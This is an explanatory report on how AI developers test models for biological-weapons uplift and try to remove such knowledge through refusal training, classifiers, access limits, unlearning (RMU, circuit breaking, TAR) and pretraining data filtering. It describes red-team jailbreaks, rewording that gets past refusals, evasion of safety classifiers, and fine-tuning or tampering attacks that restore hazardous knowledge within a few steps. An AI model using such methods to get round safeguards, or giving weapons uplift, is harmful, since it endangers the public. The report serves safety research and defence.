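# Filtering Biological Weapons Knowledge out of AI Models after Red-Team Findings

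## What is a biological red-team finding, and where can it be fixed?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text, a small part of which concerns biological weapons. Developers therefore test new models for dangerous biology before releasing them. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which testers, often specialists in the subject, deliberately try to draw harmful help or behaviour out of the model. Biology is one of four fields that developers group as CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When red-teamers find a problem, the developer can act on it at several points, ranging from the rules about who may open an account back to pretraining data filtering, the removal of chosen text before training begins.

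The choice is hard because much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate science and weapons work. Knowing how a virus passes between hosts is useful to both a vaccine designer and an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, gives the plainer example of a request to explain the main weaknesses of national plans for responding to a biological threat. The request might come from an emergency planner or from someone hoping to exploit those weaknesses.

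### How a model comes to know biology

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to predict what text comes next. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the training program repeatedly compares the model's prediction of the next word in a passage with the actual word, then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Nobody enters facts directly, but a model can predict the text of a virology paper well only if its weights encode some virology, and after billions or trillions of examples they encode a good deal of it. The facts are spread across the weights, so there is no single entry that an engineer could find and delete. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised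 chips, so developers are reluctant to repeat it.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on much smaller, chosen sets of examples. They show it good answers to imitate, including refusals, and reward the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining and mostly changes what the model says rather than what it knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, quotes an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues that calls this effect a "wrapper", a thin layer over capabilities that remain in the model and that a little more fine-tuning can revive.

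The developer builds a product around the finished model, with a chat window, usually some filters, and perhaps web search. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that contains models such as GPT-5. The developer can fix a red-team finding in the model or in the rest of the product.

### Refusal failures and dangerous capabilities

A red-team result can be a refusal failure, where the model answered a question it should have refused, or a capability finding, where the model has enough knowledge and reasoning ability to help someone with a biological weapon. Either can occur without the other. A model may answer after a crude trick but give only information found in a school textbook, which is embarrassing for the developer but not dangerous. Another model may refuse every tester's request but still have a lot of knowledge an attacker would want, so it is safe only as long as its refusals hold.

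Developers can test a model's capability and behaviour separately, and neither result follows from the other. Anthropic's July 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 5 describes both kinds of test for political influence campaigns. The company measured capability with a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and found it well below the level needed to run a campaign by itself. It measured behaviour with the fully trained model, which refused.

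A capability finding also needs a measure of how much the model adds, since almost any educated person could offer an attacker some help. The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with ordinary resources such as web search. Researchers can rarely measure uplift on the real task, because a realistic trial might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and publishing its results could spread dangerous information. Instead, they often test harmless procedures that require similar skills, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and the results so far are mixed.

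Partly for this reason, a capability finding often means that the developer could not rule out a dangerous capability. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its tests had not shown that the model crossed the company's threshold for help with CBRN weapons, but the company could not rule this out, so it switched on stronger safeguards. OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT Agent.

### One finding and its possible repairs

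In a hypothetical case, a developer hires a microbiologist to test a new model. She asks for help with a step that would matter to someone building a weapon, and the model refuses. When she rewords the request, the model answers fully and correctly, with advice she doesn't find in an afternoon of searching. Her report contains a refusal failure and, quite possibly, a capability finding.

The easiest response is more refusal training. The developer adds the tester's reworded request and many variants of it to the fine-tuning examples, and trains the model to decline them. If the variants are good, the model will also decline wordings that weren't in the examples. This training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the knowledge in place, so the next tester who finds a new way to disguise the request gets the same answer. Developers need examples of an attack before they can train against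 it, and attackers keep producing new methods. One public effort to break leading models collected more than 60,000 successful attacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a second, usually smaller model that reads what users type and what the main model writes, and blocks exchanges that look dangerous. The classifier might catch the microbiologist's reworded request even if the main model doesn't refuse it. But a patient user can get around a classifier by splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. A strict classifier will also block honest scientists, as happened in 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company began with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a finer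 one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses.

The developer can also restrict access. It might open the model first to a small, closely monitored group, or require proof of identity before unlocking sensitive subjects. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the company's most capable model for biology and cybersecurity research, which is available only to vetted organisations. Such a scheme would let the microbiologist keep her access while blocking anonymous strangers. The model still has the same knowledge, however, so the protection depends on the quality of the vetting. People with stolen credentials can get around it, and legitimate users without an institution behind them may be shut out.

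None of these measures changes what the model knows. In unlearning, the developer alters the trained model to try to remove chosen knowledge. If this worked perfectly, the microbiologist could trick the model into cooperating and still get nothing of value. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for unlearning and suggests combining it with restricted access, so that the public gets the unlearned model and approved virologists get the full one. But unlearning may suppress the knowledge more than it removes it. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of possible fixes by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warns that relatively modest effort may reverse unlearning, and that a model may work out the missing facts from related ones it kept.

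Filtering happens earlier still, before pretraining. The developer uses keyword lists or classifiers to find documents on the hazardous subject in the training text, then removes them. This can't fix the model that the microbiologist tested, which has already learned the material. Her finding can only inform the next model, and only if the developer is willing to pay for another pretraining run. Filtering also doesn't remove anything from the internet or stop a model from reading a document that a user gives it. Because the knowledge is dual-use, a filter broad enough to catch the dangerous text will probably remove some useful science too. The benefit is that the new model never learns the filtered material, so there is much less to suppress later.

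In July 2025, the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' published safety frameworks. All of them included refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs, and some also included data filtering and unlearning. The survey also lists measures outside the AI system, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would hinder an attacker regardless of which model gave the advice.

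### Why open weights change the choice

All of this assumes that the developer keeps control of the model. Developers keep control of closed-weight models, which run on computers the company controls. Users reach these models through a website or an API, which lets other software send requests. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, but the company can still inspect or repair the result before anyone uses it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and change.

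Suppose the microbiologist's model had open weights. Anyone could run it at home without the classifier, which was a separate program on the developer's servers. The developer could no longer vet users or see what they asked. The refusals would still come with the weights, but users could train them away. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language account of the study by O'Brien and colleagues, notes that people can undo such safeguards even by accident, while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. If the developer learned of the microbiologist's finding after release and published a corrected version, nobody would have to install it. Hosting sites could take down the old files, which would stop casual users, but copies on private disks would remain.

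The two remaining repairs, unlearning and filtering, act on the model's knowledge. How useful they are depends on whether they survive adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore or add a harmful capability. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of such training, or of other internal modification, that it can withstand. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer could consistently undo earlier techniques. A red-team finding also comes too late if the model's weights are already public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore places both careful filtering of the training data and testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining, before release.

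If developers kept all capable models closed, people would lose the benefits of open weights. Researchers without a large budget can study an open model from the inside, small groups can adapt one to a neglected language, and hospitals can run one without sending patient data to another company. Closed weights could also be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said there were no known confirmed thefts as of December 2025. Developers of closed models therefore have some reason to care about what their weights contain, though a weaker one than developers of open models have.

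### Proxy knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

No responsible developer would publish the microbiologist's transcript, but researchers need a test they can share in order to compare repairs. A public exam on how to make a biological weapon would help people make one, so researchers test proxy knowledge, which is publishable knowledge related to weapons work that stands in for the dangerous knowledge.

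The standard test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Li and colleagues built for more than $200,000. They sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. Red is weapons knowledge itself. Yellow lies between them and includes expert-level virology. All the questions test yellow knowledge, which leads to red knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. Li and colleagues report 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The public release has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can learn to resist training. About 1,200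 of these are in the biology part, WMDP-Bio, which covers topics from the history of biological weapons to viral vectors, the modified viruses that carry genes into cells in gene therapy.

The design depends on the assumption that a model without the yellow knowledge will also lack most of the red. This seems reasonable for skills that build on one another. It is less secure for an isolated hazardous fact that appears in a document unrelated to any yellow topic, and a test made only of yellow questions could not detect that the model knew such a fact. A low score is also stronger evidence than a high one. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a low score probably lacks what it would need to help an attacker, whereas a model with a high score may still be unable to put the pieces together in the right order.

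Every WMDP question has four options and one correct answer, so a model that knows none of the answers and guesses at random will score about 25%, not zero. On 1,200 questions, its score would fall between about 22.5% and 27.5% in 95% of runs. Higher scores also need correcting for lucky guesses. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so a score of 50% corresponds to knowing only a third of the answers.

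Real models don't guess purely at random. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, without any knowledge of biology. By the formula above, that score would correspond to knowing 28% of the material. To prevent such shortcuts, they made two smaller versions of the test. One has 868 questions and leaves out those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and presents each possible answer separately, so that the model cannot compare them.

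## How strong is the evidence that AI models help people make biological weapons?

A high score on WMDP doesn't show that a model could help someone build a weapon. Since 2023, researchers have looked for more direct evidence by having experts question models, asking volunteers to write attack plans with and without AI, and, in 2025, testing beginners in a laboratory. Recent models do extremely well on written tests and seem to help people write better plans. In the laboratory, where the evidence matters most, researchers have so far measured a small benefit or none.

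### The first studies

In July 2023 Anthropic published an account of one of the first red-teaming exercises on biological weapons, in which biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning its models. They found that the models sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though not often in most areas. Anthropic thought the benefit to an attacker was probably small at the time but could become serious within two or three years. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show how much of this advice a determined person would have found with a search engine.

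Two studies published in January 2024 compared people who had only the internet with people who also had a language model. In one, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND, an American research organisation, asked small teams to plan a biological attack, allowing each member up to 80 hours of work over seven weeks. Expert graders found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. But the study had only about a dozen teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

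OpenAI's study, by Patwardhan and colleagues, tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Participants answered questions about the stages of making a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25 points. Neither gain was statistically significant. So in early 2024 developers had expert testimony that models could produce worrying answers, but little evidence that models helped an attacker much more than a search engine did.

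### The decisions of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. These safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), are meant for models that could substantially help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Perrigo describes the uplift trials behind the decision in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic compared how novices performed using Opus 4 without its safeguards and using Google or less advanced models, and biosecurity experts graded the results. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that novices performed significantly better with Opus 4 than with either.

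Anthropic described a trial in its system card, the safety report it publishes with each model. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. This effect is much larger than RAND or OpenAI had found, but each group had only eight to ten people, and the graders assessed written plans, not whether participants could carry them out.

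Kaplan told Perrigo that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out". He didn't present the trial as proof of danger, and said Anthropic would lower its protections if further tests showed they weren't needed. The ASL-3 measures included classifiers that look for the long chains of specific questions a weapon builder might ask, stronger security against theft of the weights, and a bounty for universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat all of a model's safeguards at once. One researcher had already earned $25,000 for finding one.

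OpenAI made a similar decision that summer. Its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, gives a High rating to models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent this rating in July but acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, gave GPT-5 the same rating with almost the same caveat. The rating didn't follow a jump in ability. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5 for OpenAI and found it about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had released in April without a High rating.

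### Written tests and the experts who took them

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, which has 322 questions on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The test-taker must select every true statement and no false ones, so guessing helps much less than on WMDP. Flipping a coin for each statement would get about 6% of the four-statement questions right and 0.1% of the ten-statement ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 virology experts averaged 22.1%.

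Models began outscoring human experts some time ago, and the gap has since widened. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the product's biological filters switched off. The table compares its results with those of GPT-5 and human experts, who answered only questions matched to their specialties.

| SecureBio test | Human experts | GPT-5, 2025 | GPT-5.5, 2026 |
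|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.6% | 41.4% | 52.0% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.8% | 53.7% | 64.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.4% | 48.0% | 56.2% |

The expert figures are averages, but GPT-5.5 also scored higher than every individual expert on all three tests. On a fourth test, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored higher than everyone except one person who had answered only two questions.

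SecureBio's other results were harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 performed well but set no records on tasks that required it to act as an agent and use software for biological design, and it refused one group of these tasks so often that few results were left to analyse. Three experienced laboratory scientists also spent about 22 hours talking with the model. It usually kept to general concepts and withheld practical detail, but they could sometimes weaken its refusals by giving a benign purpose for a request. It also sometimes refused and then gave part of the answer anyway. SecureBio thought this pattern would probably limit how much the model helped novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from its research guidance.

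The high VCT scores are good evidence that models have practical virology knowledge, but weaker evidence that they could help with an attack. The test leaves out openly hazardous material, for the same reason as WMDP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes another developer's use of the test, therefore treats a score as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

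### Where the newest models stand

OpenAI and Anthropic each have two thresholds for biology. The lower one, which OpenAI calls High and Anthropic calls CB-1 (for chemical and biological), concerns known weapons and people without much expertise. CB-1 applies to models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.

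The upper threshold concerns new weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines a CB-2 model as one that could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this threshold among those updated since the company's previous risk report, so its older and newer ratings may not be strictly comparable.

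Both companies now treat their leading models as above the lower threshold and below the upper one. OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as High in September 2026 after it met the company's marks on three of four tests. OpenAI had set most of those marks near the score of the 80th-percentile expert. One of the three passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra scored 63% on a 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, below the mark of 80%. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, because a model might know what it declines to say, and the score rose to 90%. This method gives a reasonable upper limit on what the model knows, but a poor estimate of how much it knows. OpenAI also thinks that two of the four tests may have become too easy to be useful.

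Astra did not reach the Critical level on any of OpenAI's four current tests for it. The tests involve predicting the results of unpublished experiments, such as which variants of a harmless gene-therapy virus will assemble properly. Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also has a High rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It scored about 61% on the VCT, some three points above its predecessor, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It did worse on molecular biology and on rare specialist knowledge, and SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological ability.

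Anthropic is less sure about its strongest models. Opus 5 scored 59% on the VCT, and its scores of 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks were above the company's mark of 0.80. Anthropic treats it as a CB-1 model but says nobody can be fully confident whether it crosses that line. Anthropic decided that the more capable Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this decision much less clear than earlier ones and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1 with "some uncertainty", and in November 2026 it also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2.

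Steph Guerra, who led an August 2026 RAND report on safeguards, told Owens (2026) in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether beginners with a chatbot can do the physical work, which none of these ratings shows. It was the largest public trial of its kind. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind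 and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

The participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. Before seeing the results, the team registered its main question, which was how many people would complete the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

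Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences on individual tasks. The largest was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

Hong and colleagues did find signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group finished the cell culture task about six days sooner and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, knowing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

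The main result is imprecise because there were only nine successes. The data are compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to finish as the others. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It can't rule out that AI doubled a very small chance of success, which could still matter if many people tried.

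### Why the results disagree

During the summer of the trial, OpenAI's o3 was scoring 42% on the VCT, nearly twice the experts' average. So a model can outscore virologists on a written test while models give beginners little measurable help in the lab. There are several reasons for this gap, and they support different conclusions.

Answering a written test is easier for a model than helping a beginner in a laboratory, because an expert has already noticed the problem, described the relevant details and listed the possible explanations. A beginner may not notice that anything is wrong. If she does, she has to describe it well enough to get a useful answer, judge whether the answer is right and then carry it out. The last step needs tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead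 of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands should do.

The models' advice was also part of the problem. Hong and colleagues found from the chat records that participants could get good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

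Planning trials test more than exams do, because a person has to draw the information out of the model and organise it. But a plan can score highly and still contain an error that would ruin the project. *Section 2*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 2026 virology planning trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants who had Mythos Preview's help still averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. *CB Threat Models*, from the same notes, reports that Mythos Preview also tended to over-engineer its designs and was poor at separating workable approaches from unworkable ones.

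Modest help from AI at each stage of a long project can combine into a large effect. Suppose a project has three independent stages, and AI makes success at each stage 1.25 times as likely, about the ratio in the cell culture task. The chance of completing all three then rises by a factor of 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25, or nearly 2. If AI gives no help at one stage, the factor falls to about 1.6, and if its advice at that stage is misleading, the gain from the other two may vanish. Few people finish with or without AI, so researchers need a very large trial to tell these possibilities apart.

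Short tests and long projects can rank models differently, even when no human beginners are involved. Anthropic found that Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several automated biology tests. The company then gave both models a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 fell short in both of its attempts, one of which produced 17 unranked designs after dropping part of the goal. Developers have started to add tests that more closely resemble laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of an outside evaluation in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out simulated experiments on harmless organisms, though such simulations still require no manual skill.

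The laboratory trial could also overstate or understate the risk. Its participants had a stocked laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and harmless materials that nobody would try to stop them from obtaining. But they worked alone for eight weeks, while a real group might have more time and some training. The trial also provides no evidence about experts, whom SecureBio and Anthropic now worry about more. The best model scores on the VCT have risen from about 42% to 61% since the trial, so a null result from mid-2025 is weak reassurance about models released in late 2026.

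### What a precautionary rating means

When OpenAI rates a model High, or Anthropic treats one as CB-1, the company is deciding on safeguards under uncertainty. It isn't claiming that the model has helped anyone make a weapon, or that a trial has shown it could. OpenAI noted that further laboratory studies might reverse its conclusion about GPT-6 Astra.

The case for acting this early is that unnecessary safeguards would lose a company some money and annoy some biologists, while a company that waits for proof might not get it until there is an attack. Kaplan compared most terrorist acts, which might kill ten or a hundred people, with COVID, which killed millions. Even a small chance of that many deaths can justify a good deal of caution.

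The argument justifies caution but is not evidence of uplift, and people who cite the ratings as findings read too much into them. The companies also set their own thresholds, choose most of the tests and judge the results. Perrigo points out that Anthropic's policy was voluntary and breaking it carried no penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation. This discretion could lead a company to understate a risk that would delay a release, or to overstate one because warning about dangerous abilities advertises a powerful model.

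A precautionary rating can slow the search for better evidence. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic writes that once the right protections are in place, exactly how capable a model is matters less, and the company may discuss the question in less detail. It ran no uplift trial or expert red-teaming on biology for Opus 5, because it judged Mythos 5 to be more capable and expected that this costly work would change nothing. That makes sense for a single release, but if developers reason this way each time, the models most people use will have biology ratings that nobody has checked by testing what people can do with them.

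## Why did refusals, output filters and unlearning not settle the problem?

From 2024 onwards, researchers used attacks to test safeguards that don't require another round of pretraining. Classifiers held up rather well on models that stay on the developer's servers. Refusal training and unlearning mostly hid the knowledge, and a few further training steps often restored it.

### What refusal training leaves behind

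Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place because a small change to the weights is enough to make the model recognize dangerous questions and decline to answer them.

A low WMDP score is good evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge only if the score stays low when somebody tries to raise it. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, to prefer a refusal to the correct answer on questions about hazardous topics. They then scored it on WMDP-Bio by taking whichever of the four options the model rated most probable, so that a refusal could not conceal an answer. The score fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, barely above guessing. After they fine-tuned the model on ten examples that excluded the hazardous material, the score rose to 57.0%. Ten harmless examples can't teach virology,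 so most of the knowledge must have been there all along.

Other refusal-trained models are just as fragile. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) attacked eight versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests, and defeated the safety training in every case by changing the weights or activations. They also point out that Meta reported no such tests in its published accounts of red-teaming Llama 2 and Llama 3, although anyone could download and retrain those models.

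### Classifiers on a served model

Anthropic's best-known answer to jailbreaks leaves the main model unchanged and adds two classifiers. One checks the user's request, and the other scores the answer as the main model produces it, cutting it off once the predicted harm passes a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the classifiers are trained. The team starts with a "constitution", here a list of plain-language rules describing permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses the rules to write large numbers of harmless and harmful exchanges, which the team varies by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak styles. The classifiers are trained on these examples. When a new threat appears, Anthropic can rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

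The company invited 405 people to break a prototype by getting it to answer ten forbidden CBRN questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused too many ordinary requests. A later version, which was not the one used in this human test, was more practical. It added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic and 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

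A year later Anthropic had largely closed that gap. In 695,000 red-teaming queries against the older design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found 13 serious weaknesses, including four that worked on every target question, as they report in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their replacement judges the question and the answer together. A probe, which is a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, screens all traffic using little compute, and a larger classifier then examines the suspicious part. The new system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Experts outside the bounty programme broke an intermediate version, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

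Evading the classifiers can also make the advice worse. On a set of difficult science questions, two ways of evading the older system cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the damage varied so much that a better method might barely reduce accuracy.

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own product, but the results are fair evidence that classifiers can protect a served model with tolerable drawbacks. These protections don't help once people can download the model, because they can run it without any of them, even the probe.

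### How RMU works

Unlearning seemed to offer a way around this because it changes the weights that people download. It also appealed to researchers who had ruled out filtering. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, called it impractical to filter a pretraining dataset and train again because such datasets are so large. Li and colleagues objected that an attacker could restore filtered information by fine-tuning. They published an unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), along with the WMDP benchmark, and later studies use RMU as their standard of comparison.

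RMU needs a forget set, the material a model should not know, and a retain set, the material it should keep. For biology, the forget set was scientific papers that experts had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, and the retain set was Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues had also assembled a retain set of general biology papers, but RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common, because training on similar texts tended to restore what the model was supposed to forget.

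A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every token, a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, chooses one fairly early layer (the seventh in Zephyr-7B) and draws a random direction, *u*, that stays the same throughout. It then fine-tunes the model to reduce the sum of two errors:

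forget loss = average of ‖*A*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖² over tokens *t* in the forget set

retain loss = average of ‖*A*(*t*) − *A*₀(*t*)‖² over tokens *t* in the retain set

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

*A*(*t*) stands for the activations of the model under repair at the chosen layer, *A*₀(*t*) for those of the frozen copy, and ‖ ‖² for the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The forget loss is small when every hazardous passage produces activations near the same meaningless point, *c* · *u*, where *c* sets how far the point is from zero. The retain loss is small when ordinary text produces the same activations as before. Its weight is *α*, which was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B.

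The training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, and lasts a few hundred steps at most. Afterwards, a hazardous passage produces abnormally large activations that the later layers can't make use of. An earlier version of the method steered the activations towards those of a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that the method worked because it made the activations large, and that their direction hardly mattered, so a random one was enough.

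The table gives their results for three open-weight models, with scores on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, as a check on general knowledge.

| Model | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 31.2% | 58.1% | 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% | 30.7% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% | 34.0% | 68.2% | 67.1% |

After correction for lucky guesses, RMU cut Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP-Bio from about 52% to about 8%. The best of the three older methods in the comparison lowered the uncorrected score only to 43.8%, and it took seven points off the model's MMLU score. RMU also removed much of the models' ordinary virology knowledge, but Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell about as far on 122 questions that Li and colleagues had judged too sensitive to publish as it did on the public test.

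Li and colleagues also checked the edited model for hidden knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on its activations recovered hardly any answers, which they took as a sign that RMU did more than mask the information. An automated search for a jailbreak, which broke the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps, got only gibberish from the edited version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. Yet they had changed only three layers, and conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they fine-tuned an edited model on their cybersecurity forget set, its cybersecurity score recovered. They set this problem aside, arguing that a company with a closed model can always apply unlearning as the last step before deployment.

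### Circuit breaking and latent adversarial training

Later methods tried to make the edit harder to undo. Circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, also changes activations but does not push them toward a fixed target. It trains the model until its activations on harmful material are perpendicular to the original model's, so the two have as little in common as possible. If the model starts a harmful answer, the changed activations should keep it from completing that answer.

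At each step of latent adversarial training, an optimiser searches for a small change to the model's activations that would bring back the unwanted answers. The training then adjusts the weights so that the model does not produce them even with that change in place. Sheshadri and colleagues developed a form of this method that researchers can add to RMU. Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR), from Tamirisa and colleagues, applies the same idea to the weights by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training.

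Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to recover it with five prompt-based attacks and six tampering attacks. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for some of the methods, before and after the most successful attack of each kind.

| Method | WMDP-Bio, no attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MMLU |
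|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% |

Circuit breaking best balanced removing hazardous biology knowledge with preserving everything else, and prompting recovered little of what it removed. That makes it attractive for a served model, and EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute later combined it with filtering. But tampering restored nearly all of the removed knowledge. A model treated with RMU and latent adversarial training regained more than one treated with RMU alone, even though the addition should have made it more resistant. TAR withstood tampering but left the model hardly able to hold a conversation. It scored 0.12 on a test of fluency and helpfulness, compared with 0.78 for the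 original.

None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. These results all come from one fairly small model, and Che and colleagues warn that others may behave differently.

### Suppressed and absent knowledge

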